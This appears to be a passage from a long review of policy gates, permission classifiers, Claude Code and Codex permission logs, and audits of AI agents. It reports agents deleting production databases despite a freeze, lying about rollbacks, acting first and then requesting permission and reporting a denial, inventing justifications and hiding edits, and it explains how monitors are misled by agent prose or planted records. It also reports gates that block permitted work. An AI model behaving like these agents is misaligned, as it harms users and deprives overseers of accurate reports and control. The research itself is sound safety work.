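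Even a precise denial message may not lead the agent to the right next step. In another airline run, the customer confirmed a booking, the booking tool failed on a formatting error, and the agent retried. The gate denied the retry because each confirmation covers one attempt. The agent told the customer that the policy gate had blocked the booking, then handed the case to a human colleague with a note naming the correct rule. A second "yes" from the customer would have satisfied that rule.

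### When a false statement becomes a fact

The lie about the booking date fails because a record contradicts it, but no record contains the customer's reason for cancelling. If a customer whose insurance covers illness has changed their plans but says they are ill, the fourth ground holds on the facts available to the gate, and the cancellation goes through. Replay would give the same verdict every time. The customer's statement even counts as an authoritative fact, in the sense that the model didn't write it.

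The gate in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* denied some calls in which the agent had supplied an unconfirmed reason for cancelling. Requiring confirmation helps only when the agent made up the reason, because a customer can confirm a false one. To detect false reasons that customers confirm, the airline would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a medical certificate.

An attacker may also be able to plant a record that the gate relies on. For a simulated bank from the AgentDojo benchmark, Yu and colleagues compiled a rule that allows payments to anyone the user has named or who already appears in the account's history. Someone who sent the user a small sum would appear in that history, and the gate would then allow payments to them. The benchmark's attacks can't create transactions, so nobody has measured how well this would work.

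Honest messages can produce false facts too. In one simulated office task, a user asked the agent to delete file 11. The gate blocked the deletion, and the agent then deleted file 1. The gate allowed this because the number 1 appeared in the user's request, though only as the number of a list item.

### Violations and task success with the compiled rules

Yu and colleagues counted violations by replaying the recorded conversations through separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop. Each pair of figures below gives the result without the gate, then with it.

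| Company and agent model | Changes that broke a rule | Changes carried out | Runs completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, gemma-4-26B | 66.3% → 2.6% | 353 → 116 | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Airline, Llama-3.3-70B | 86.9% → 7.1% | 413 → 28 | 22.8% → 46.8% |
| Shop, gemma-4-26B | 30.8% → 6.9% | 611 → 582 | 52.4% → 50.2% |

Violations fall sharply in every row, but the airline's gain in task success is harder to interpret, because many airline tasks call for a refusal and an agent can score better there just by doing less. With the gate on, Llama completed 117 of 250 runs correctly but made only 28 changes in total, so at least 89 of its successes changed nothing in the database.

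Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, provide more evidence of this. Their gate blocks actions that it can't find a way to reverse, without applying any of the airline's policy. It still raised the airline scores of four of the six models tested, but overall it improved only 8 of 18 combinations of model and company. On the retail tasks, it cut GPT-OSS-120B's average score from 0.455 to 0.213.

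The shop is the better test of the compiled rules, because the agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it. With the gate, violations fell from 188 to 40, while successful runs fell only slightly, from 239 to 229. Runs that broke the policy could still count as successful, and 52 of the successful runs without the gate contained a violation, compared with 11 with it.

The violation rates also depend on which clauses the measuring rules include. If one "yes" from the customer may cover several announced changes, the airline's starting rate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%. An audit of the shop's measuring rules found that they missed violations of two clauses, one about where refunds go and one about exchanging an item for itself. Adding those clauses raised the rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the compiled rules didn't cover them either. The airline's measuring rules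 also don't check whether the insurance covers the customer's reason for cancelling.

No rule set in these trials is presented as containing a whole policy. The compiler found candidate rules in 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and in 8 of the shop policy's 12. *LEANGUARD*, the system that takes its facts from the host program's records, has 45 hand-reviewed rules for the benchmark's three companies, which cover only the part of the policies that tools can enforce. The original version of the benchmark had known problems with the grading or wording of 24 of its 50 airline tasks, according to Princeton HAL's page *Benchmark*. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set.

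How much useful work a gate prevents depends on the job. In the simulated bank, the compiled rules cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, but also cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. In a simulated office chat, they cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often involve messaging a person or opening a link that the agent found while reading, and a rule that allows only targets the user named can't distinguish that from an attack. Enforced restrictions also reduce the number of tasks coding agents complete. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) limited the network access, file access and privileges of 12 coding agents, and each agent's completion rate fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points.

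A model could instead read the conversation and judge each change. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a verifier of this kind and ran it on the same 250 airline simulations. It made 347 model calls, and the average simulation took 37.1 seconds, 74% longer than with the compiled rules. The rules take about 3 microseconds per decision and need no model call. Task success was about the same, at 47.2% against 47.6%. With a smaller model running locally as the verifier, the agent solved 16% of tasks on all five attempts, half the share it solved with the rules.

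Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did poorly as a judge in the audit of the measuring rules. It disagreed with the rules on 77 of 159 sampled changes. In 30 of those, the transcript showed that the model had a fact wrong. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier fell outside the 24-hour window. Most of the other disagreements were about how to read the policy's confirmation clause, and neither reading was plainly wrong.

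### Three evaluators with the same facts

In those comparisons, both the evaluator and its input differed, since the verifier read raw conversations and the gate read prepared facts. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave three evaluators the same facts: a solver that derives the verdict from logic rules, a Python program with hand-written conditions, and GPT-OSS-120B with the policy in its prompt.

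All three gave the expected verdict in all 20 scenarios, eight of which involved several steps. For example, the policy allows an agent to read customer records from a database and to update a project on GitHub, but forbids doing one after the other because that could send the records outside the firm.

In this test, having the policy written out in full mattered more than the choice of evaluator. Scores fell when the researchers removed parts of the policy and kept the facts the same. Without its rules about combinations, the Python program got 16 of 20 right and allowed four forbidden workflows. A simpler version of the program got 12. The model got 15 when its prompt no longer spelled out the rules, blocking four lawful requests and allowing a forbidden one.

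The paper acknowledges that the perfect scores are weak evidence because the same people designed the scenarios and the rules. The scores also cover only the verdicts, not the short labels each evaluator attached to explain its decision. The logic program's labels follow from the rules that fired, while the model's labels are its own explanation. Equal accuracy on 20 verdicts can't show that the labels were equally faithful.

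Ravindran and Deochake warn that their rules are an executable specification, not proof that the policy is complete, and that a missing exception can still produce a wrong verdict. This happened when their system, which also decides whether to admit tools, was tested on 16 of them. The logic rules were 88% accurate when the facts came from descriptions and observed behaviour, but adding facts from the source code lowered accuracy to 81%. The new facts showed that a harmless terminal tool could run other programs and capture the screen, and the rules rejected it because they had no exception for a tool that is powerful for a legitimate reason.

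### How many written rules a permission pattern can express

The airline gates use custom code to look up booking times and cabins. Many users of coding agents have only the product's built-in settings and a text file of instructions, named CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. The model reads this file, but nothing outside the model enforces it. A permission rule, in contrast, can block a command, file path or web domain that matches a pattern.

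*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many of the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files a built-in control could enforce without extra code. Software picked out 4,661 passages containing words such as "must" or "never". Claude Sonnet 5 then classified 870 of them as security rules and matched 16.6% of those to a control.

That figure is too high. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers, then settled their disagreements. They accepted only about 35% of the model's matches, after weighting for how the sample was drawn. They estimated that 4.4% of the security rules have a matching control (95% interval 2.6% to 6.7%). A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including any condition or approval, without blocking many safe actions. Under one practitioner's looser reading, a control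 needed only to be able to target the right command or file, and the estimate was 14.3%.

These are some of the rules from the files, a few of them paraphrased:

| Written rule | Can a built-in control enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run `rails credentials` | Yes | A deny rule can match the command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | An ask rule can match the git command |
| Never commit secrets | No | A pattern can't inspect what a commit contains |
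| Run `npm publish` only for a release | No | A pattern can't tell a release from any other occasion |
| The backend may read a certain account field but never write to it | No | A file path doesn't show what the code in the file does |
| Delete the team only after all its members have shut down | No | The permission check can't see whether they have |
| Only calls to language-model services may leave the network | No | A list of allowed domains doesn't express what the data is for |

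A rule's wording doesn't show which kind it is. "Never" can introduce a ban on a single command or a ban on leaking secrets, and a rule's author can't tell from the file or the product whether anything will enforce it.

The 4.4% applies to one product's settings in August 2026, and to rules that the keyword search could find. In 50 files that a reader checked in full, the search had caught 63 of 95 security rules. Most of the repositories were also small and recent.

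Software could enforce some of the other 95%, since Yan excluded hooks and other added code. A secret scanner can search a commit for passwords, and a script could check whether the team's members have shut down, just as the airline gates look up a booking time. The model that did the classifying estimated that extra code could check about half of the 870 rules, but nobody verified that estimate. Some rules would still need judgement. A gate can enforce the firm's ban on emailing confidential files to outsiders because someone has labelled the files, but it couldn't enforce "don't send anything sensitive" without such labels.

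A written rule with no matching control also leaves no decision reason in the permission log. If an agent commits a password despite the ban in its instructions, the log may show that a rule allowed `git commit`, but it will contain nothing about the ban, because the ban was given only to the model.

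## What deployed coding agents record about their permission decisions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, the classifier reads the CLAUDE.md file, as the agent does, so a line like "never force push" can lead to a block that no permission pattern would have produced. To find out later why the push failed, a reviewer has to rely on what the product stored, and Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, store quite different things.

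### The order of checks in Claude Code

Anthropic describes six steps that can settle a proposed tool call:

1. *Hooks.* A hook can deny the call. If it returns "allow", the deny and ask rules still apply.
2. *Deny rules.* A match ends the check with a denial, even in the mode that skips ordinary permission prompts.
3. *Ask rules.* A match sends the call to the callback in step 6 for confirmation.
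4. *Permission mode.* One mode approves file edits in the working directory, for example, and another approves almost everything that gets this far.
5. *Allow rules.* A match approves the call. Claude Code also approves some harmless calls here without any rule, such as reading a file in the working directory.
6. *Callback.* The developer's own function decides the calls that remain. In an ordinary terminal session, a person answers a prompt instead.

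Auto mode changes the second half of this list. Claude Code applies the allow rules first, then approves read-only actions and most file edits in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. While auto mode is on, it ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that approves every shell command. A reviewer who finds such a rule in someone's settings therefore can't assume it approved anything during an auto mode session.

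Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Since Claude Code version 2.1.283, it has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Scripted runs start in Manual mode, where Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, hook or callback approves it.

### What the classifier reads

When Claude Code itself sends a request to the classifier, it includes the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from read-only lookups) and the CLAUDE.md content. It leaves out the agent's prose and tool results. In many sessions Anthropic's server now does the review instead, and the documentation describes that server's input in less detail.

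Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for removing the agent's prose and the tool results from the classifier's input. The agent might write that the user had implicitly approved an action, and the classifier might then allow it. An attacker's text can also enter the conversation through tool results. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on its test of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorized. A classifier that read only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

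In this design, the classifier never receives the agent's explanation, so a persuasive one can't help the agent. This goes further than Zhu and Wang's form, in which the server ignores the model's free-text summary when giving a verdict.

The classifier also loses information it sometimes needs. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent cancels job abc123. Without the tool results, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a query or made it up, or who owns the job. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* by running a checking procedure under ten model settings. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations. Adding tool outputs reduced this to 4%.

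A command's text also doesn't always show what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a compiled deployment tool also replaced the code in a source file with a comment. In the other, a database migration also dropped three tables. The paper's own system first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the approver a short report of the effects, which in both cases provided enough evidence to block the command. A reviewer can also check a reason based on such a report more easily afterwards, by comparing it with the recorded file changes.

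Anthropic has restored a little of the missing information from sources that the model doesn't write. Claude Code runs `git status` itself before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and shows the classifier whether there is any. A firm can also use a hook to attach a note to a tool's result, and the classifier reads the note as context from the application.

### One token, then reasoning

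The classifier works in two stages. The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides.

On Anthropic's sample of real tool calls, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5%. The classifier therefore allowed the great majority of calls without writing a reason, which leaves no explanation to test for faithfulness. If the agent later says that the classifier allowed an upload because the destination was internal, the agent has made up that reason.

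Most blocks come with a label, such as [Data Exfiltration], that names a rule. The rules are plain-English instructions to the classifier, so the label records only which rule the classifier selected. Users can print the rules' full wording and add their own rules. Anthropic recommends describing trusted infrastructure as one would to a new engineer.

Most blocks also involve more than one judgement. The classifier ranks its rules in four tiers:

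- *Hard deny* rules block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in rule on data exfiltration is one.
- *Soft deny* rules block an action unless something below overrides them. The rule against force pushes is one.
- *Allow* rules are exceptions to the soft deny rules.
- *Explicit user intent* overrides the soft blocks that remain, if the user specifically described the action.

To block a force push under a soft deny rule, the classifier has to conclude that the rule applies, that no exception does, and that the user didn't ask for the push. The label covers only the first conclusion. In the email policy, a matching deny rule was enough to confirm a denial because nothing could outrank it. A soft block is more like an allow verdict because both also depend on what didn't match.

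User intent is the hardest part to get right. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through, and in most of them the model had recognized the danger but mistaken something in the conversation for consent. A request to clean up a pull request, for example, doesn't authorize a force push. Under the current rules, even "you can force-push" authorizes nothing unless the user names the branch, and an approval normally covers one action. But a label such as [Production Deploy] doesn't show which of the user's messages the classifier considered, or how it read them.

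The label may also leave out what affected the verdict, as the models in the hint experiments often did. The tests of auto mode described below score its verdicts, not its labels. *Ajar* (2026) had to measure auto mode from inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code. It found that auto mode denied some calls when the instruction to make them was in the system prompt, but allowed every call when the same instruction was in the user's message. So what the user had asked for affected the verdict, as the rules intend.

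Comparisons of the classifier's verdicts before and after a change to its input need to be repeated, because a verdict could change by chance. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 forbidden actions to Claude Code's classifier three times under the original requests, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these figures for an early-2026 version that ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model:

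| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The written reasoning removed most of the wrongful blocks but more than doubled the number of dangerous actions allowed. The quick check had flagged some of these actions, but the model approved them after writing out its reasoning, so a longer reason doesn't indicate a safer verdict.

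The 17% figure is the closest to ordinary use, but it is imprecise because it represents about nine actions out of 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later.

A person could make the decisions instead, but Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of manual prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. A high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts.

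To find out whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic had an outside vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught about 5%. All the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful. The commands were also chosen to be plainly dangerous, which made them the easiest kind for a classifier to catch. Still, the gap is so wide that a record of someone clicking "Yes" is weak evidence that they judged the action safe.

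Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

The firm Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models themselves stopped nearly all of these attacks. On average, only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks off. A pilot with Apollo Research, a safety company, provides better evidence because its synthetic attacks targeted the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context about repositories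 and data.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside study, found much higher miss rates on harder cases. It used 128 requests for operations work in which the user's aim is clear but the limits aren't. The agents made 253 changes, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's limits. Part of the reason is that 36.8% of all the changes were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier by design. The classifier judged the other 160 changes, and it allowed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

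Yang and colleagues ran the same requests in November on Claude Code 2.1.311, Codex 0.164.0 and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They then stated the limits in each request, such as "only artifacts in the development environment that belong to alex", and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions approved with the limits stated |
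|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 19 of 52 | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 12 of 116 | 20% to 26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 15 of 49 | 20% |

These counts don't show how the products rank, because each checker evaluated only the actions its own agent had proposed. Claude Code's drop from 70.3% in April to 54% doesn't show that it improved, because its result on the same actions ranged from 42% to 67% across repeated runs.

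The last column helps explain the high miss rates. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output, so a careful person with the same information might have approved many of them too. When the researchers stated the limits, the checkers made far fewer errors of both kinds, and the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs. However, those statements came from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions often aren't.

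Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger classifier model in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5, and the misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. They fell because the model refused all 197 requests for the reasoning stage and Claude Code blocks an action when the classifier gives no verdict, not because the model judged better. Among 224 permitted actions from another benchmark, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

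### The `tool_decision` record

Claude Code can export a stream of events to a monitoring system that the firm chooses. For permission decisions, the main one is `tool_decision`, and Anthropic documents its fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `tool_name`, `tool_use_id` | The tool, and an identifier for this particular call |
| `request_id` | The model response that contained the call |
| `tool_source` | Whether the tool is built in or comes from an outside server |
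| `decision` | Accept or reject |
| `source` | Where the decision came from: `config`, `hook` or one of four values for a user's choice |
| `permission_mode` | The mode in force when the check began |
| `classifier_verdict` | `allow`, `block`, `no_verdict` or `unavailable` |
| `classifier_category` | The built-in rule that the classifier named when it blocked the call |
| `tool_parameters` | Details of the call, such as the shell command |

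The last two fields appear only if the firm turns on detailed logging. Several others are recent; the verdict and mode fields, for example, require version 2.1.301 or later, so logs from earlier versions don't record whether a classifier was involved.

The `decision` field has no value for "ask". When Claude Code asks a person, the event records the person's answer but not why Claude Code asked. An ask rule may have required the prompt. Auto mode may also have paused, which makes prompts resume, because the classifier had blocked three actions in a row or 20 in the session. In that case, the event for the answered prompt has no classifier verdict, even though the classifier's earlier blocks caused the prompt.

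The value `config` covers too many kinds of decision. Claude Code uses it for decisions that come from project settings, personal rules, the organisation's managed policy, command-line flags, the permission mode and the classifier. It also uses `config` for tools that are always safe, for permission that a person granted earlier in the session, and when an attempt to ask somebody fails. Anthropic states that no field in the event identifies the rule or setting that refused a call.

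A reader can narrow this down by combining fields. With detailed logging on, a rejected call might have any of these records:

| `source` | Classifier fields | What decided the call |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | `block`, `data_exfiltration` | The classifier, which named that built-in rule |
| `config` | `block`, no category | The classifier, which named several rules, a custom rule or none, or a check that failed partway |
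| `config` | `no_verdict` | Nothing judged the call unsafe: the check ran but gave no usable answer |
| `config` | `unavailable` | Nothing judged the call unsafe: the request for a verdict failed |
| `config` | absent | A deny rule, a permission mode or a prompt that nobody could answer |
| `user_reject` | absent | A person who chose "No", or in scripted runs possibly a deny rule |

The category field in the second row holds only built-in names, so this event records no label for a block under a firm's own classifier rule. The last row can also mislead. In scripted runs and in applications built on Claude Code, a call that matches a deny rule in the user's personal settings also gets `user_reject`, although nobody was there to refuse it.

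Even the best of these records would leave out much of what happened in one of Anthropic's internal incidents. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Anthropic treats this kind of sharing as data exfiltration, so a current record of the block would probably contain `reject`, `config`, `auto`, `block` and `data_exfiltration`, along with the command.

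That shows that the classifier stopped the upload and which rule it named. But the event has no field for the conversation the classifier read, the wording of its rules at the time or the model that gave the verdict, and all three can change. Anthropic updates the built-in rules between releases, and users can choose a different classifier model. Claude Code doesn't save a user's instruction such as "don't push" as a rule. The classifier rereads it in the conversation at every check, so the instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

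Claude Code versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 could also send a more detailed record, a `safety_event` with a reason code. The code `rule:policySettings` meant that a rule in the organisation's managed settings had decided the call, `mode:dontAsk` meant that a permission mode had, and `classifier:auto-mode` meant that the classifier had. These codes distinguished several of the causes that `config` groups together. The event didn't include the text of the rule, but an administrator would have known which settings file to open. Anthropic withdrew the event in version 2.1.312, and no setting restores it.

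A firm can record some of the missing information itself. Claude Code can run a `PermissionDenied` hook when the classifier denies a call, and the hook receives the call's exact input. For calls that go ahead, Claude Code sends a `tool_result` event only after the tool has run, and this event shares an identifier with the earlier decision event. The parameters in the two events can differ because a hook may rewrite a call while approving it, so a reviewer who wants to know what ran should use `tool_result`.

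### Codex's reviewer and its records

OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that usually limits the agent to its workspace and blocks network access. The agent needs no approval to act within the sandbox, but it requests permission to act outside it. In Auto-review mode, a second Codex agent answers these requests instead of a person.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. OpenAI includes the agent's messages and the tool outputs, which Anthropic removes. The reviewer can therefore check who owns job abc123, but the agent's description of its own action can influence the verdict. OpenAI reports that its testers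 found ways to mislead the reviewer, and it warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security.

The post *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. In a separate set of synthetic cases where the agent went too far, the reviewer denied 90.3%. That rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real sessions.

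The post also reports that, in OpenAI's usability measurement, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This shows how rarely the reviewer blocks requests that users would approve, but not how often it is right, since users approve nearly everything, including most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

Codex records more of what the reviewer writes. The reviewer returns a written rationale with its decision, and the agent receives it after a denial. By default, Codex stores transcripts of these reviews on the user's machine. The reviewer's default policy is in Codex's public source code, so an outsider can look up its wording for a given version, though firms and users can replace parts of it. Codex also notifies the agent when a review times out, and the message says that a timeout doesn't show the action was unsafe.

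The exported events contain less detail. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex can log tool approvals and results, with the export off by default and the user's prompts hidden. An independent guide, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, lists the approval event's contents as the tool's name, the decision, and whether the decision came from the configuration or a user. OpenAI has since added a separate source value for the automatic reviewer, so the reviewer's approvals no longer look like a person's. As in Claude Code, the value for configuration doesn't identify a rule.

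Codex keeps a better record of network decisions. In a February comment on a change to Codex's code, the contributor mcgrew-oai (2026) describes an event with four parts: scope, decision, source and reason. For a blocked website, common reasons include `denied` and `not_allowed`. The names suggest that `denied` means a rule forbids the site (a determining rule) and `not_allowed` means no rule allows it (a default denial). Claude Code's `tool_decision` doesn't make this distinction.

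A written rationale is still a model's output, and the tests by Yang and colleagues show how loosely the reviewer's recorded judgements can be connected to its verdict. Besides the rationale, the reviewer rates how well the user authorized the action and how risky it is. The researchers resubmitted Codex's 84 forbidden actions with the limits stated. The results from the second of two runs were:

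| Authorization rating | Risk rating | Approved | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | any | 6 | 0 |
| Low | Medium | 16 | 14 |
| Low | High | 0 | 46 |
| None given | High | 0 | 2 |

The reviewer correctly rated 76 of the 84 actions as having low authorization but still approved 16 of them. It approved 16 and blocked 14 of the actions it rated as having low authorization and medium risk, so those ratings don't explain the verdicts. The rationales for 15 of the 16 approvals mentioned that the action was reversible, small or limited in scope. That could be the true reason, since the reviewer blocked every action it rated as high-risk, but it could also be a justification for a verdict the model would have given anyway. To find out, someone would have to make the same action irreversible, submit it several times and see whether the approvals stopped.

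## Audits and incident reports: when records can settle a claim

After an agent does damage, its owner often asks it what happened, and news reports may repeat the answer as if it came from a log. In two well-known incidents, the agent's account included some facts that others could confirm and some statements that were false or impossible to check.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building software with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from instructions in English. He had declared a code freeze, but the agent deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production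 database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that the rollback worked.

| What the agent told Lemkin | Other evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted production data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed it | True |
| Lemkin had forbidden changes without approval | Lemkin gave the same account | Confirmed by the person who gave the order |
| A rollback couldn't restore the data | Lemkin recovered it | False |
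| It had panicked when queries came back empty | None | Can't be checked |

Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, said a rollback reverses "any database changes". But Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI's "own logs" confirmed an irreversible deletion. The magazine was apparently describing the agent's messages in Lemkin's screenshots. Neither Fortune nor The Register quotes a server log or a list of the commands that ran.

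The freeze left no permission record because it was only an instruction to the model. Lemkin complained that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Masad later announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, which doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

The second incident happened on 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, said that a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's production database and its backups with one call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The title of Live Science's article, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, comes from the agent's confession. If Railway logged the call, its log could show what the agent deleted and when. The confession is the model's own explanation, and no log can confirm that it gives the real cause.

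People tend to believe confessions because confessing usually has bad consequences for the speaker, but an agent faces no such consequences. Replit's agent confessed to destroying backups, but the backups still existed.

An agent's report may also be wrong because the agent doesn't know what its command did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) argues that neither users nor agents can reliably tell how a command will affect files, and cites an agent that reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misconduct. This percentage doesn't show how often agents' reports are wrong, because it is a share of misconduct episodes only.

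### False reports about permission

An agent can also misreport the permission check itself. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built 24 kinds of task with simulated tools. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as the status of a ticket, which decides whether a certain action is authorized. In the unauthorized version, some agents did the following:

1. The agent read the fact that made the action unauthorized.
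2. It took the action anyway, and the action succeeded.
3. It asked for permission, as if the action were still pending.
4. The approver refused.
5. The agent reported that it couldn't finish the task because permission had been denied.

The approval log of such a run accurately records a request and a refusal, so an auditor who reads only that log will conclude that the control worked. To find the violation, the auditor has to compare the time of the request with the time of the action, which is in a separate record.

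Three open-weight models committed 1,081 violations after reading the deciding fact. When a model asked for permission after the violation, 70% of the final reports were false, compared with 8% otherwise. Differences between the models explain part of that gap. Muse, one of the three, often asked afterwards, and about 70% of its reports were false whether it had asked or not. After adjusting for model and task, Fayyazi and colleagues found that false reports were 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

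Not knowing what happened doesn't explain most of these false reports. Inserting the true activity log just before the agent wrote its report only lowered the rate of false reports after late requests from 80% to 71%. The violations themselves were fairly rare, occurring in 2% to 13% of runs, depending on the model.

Other agents made up a justification before acting. Fayyazi and colleagues examined 894 changes that four older commercial models made in the customer-service benchmark used to test rule-based gates. In 26% of the 227 changes that broke the policy, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that the booking was less than 24 hours old. No agent did this before any of the 667 permitted changes.

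The paper also cites cases from outside its own tests. Deployed coding agents merged code without authorization and falsely claimed that someone had approved it. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview hid unauthorized edits from the change history. Even a record separate from the agent's report is therefore poor evidence if the agent can alter it.

### Comply, violate or undecidable

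In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask what an auditor can conclude from a record alone. They consider only structural policies, which a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". Checking a record against such a policy gives *comply*, *violate* or, if the record lacks something needed to choose between those two, *undecidable*.

They prove a simple proposition about missing fields. Let π be a policy and F the set of fields needed to decide it. Let S be the steps whose records could help, including any approval steps, and assume there is at least one. For each step s, let R(s) be the set of fields about s that an auditor can recover from the record. The proposition is:

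If some field f in F is missing from R(s) for every s in S, then π is undecidable.

Deciding π requires every field in F to appear somewhere in the records of those steps, which means F must be a subset of the union of all the sets R(s). But f is in none of those sets, so π is undecidable.

Nian and colleagues admit that this isn't a deep result, since it follows almost directly from the definition of "decidable". It matters in practice because a log's format can determine in advance which questions an audit can answer. If the format has no field for an email's recipient, every policy that depends on the recipient is undecidable for every email, however many the log contains. Claude Code's decision event doesn't identify the rule that refused a call, so an auditor can't use it to check a policy that only the firm's managed rules may block deployments.

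The proposition applies only to fields that are needed in every case. Under the four-rule email policy, a missing confidentiality label doesn't matter for a 26 MB video, but it could leave the verdict on a 1 MB file undecidable. An auditor should therefore check whether a missing field matters to the request before calling the verdict undecidable.

Steps missing from a log cause similar problems. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the sent email, nobody can tell whether the agent sent it normally or reworded it to get around the policy.

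Investigators can't later recover a field that left no trace anywhere, though they can sometimes infer from a passage's text which agent wrote it. Signing an old log protects it only against later changes, and someone may have altered it before it was signed.

Keeping better records needn't slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues report that their own tool, which checks each call and writes a signed record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. They haven't yet done a complete audit of a deployed agent.

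### One claim about a month of emails

Firms usually make claims about many actions at once. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent summarises the documents in a client folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim yet, because it doesn't specify which emails it covers or what counts as approval.

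Zhao and colleagues call a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

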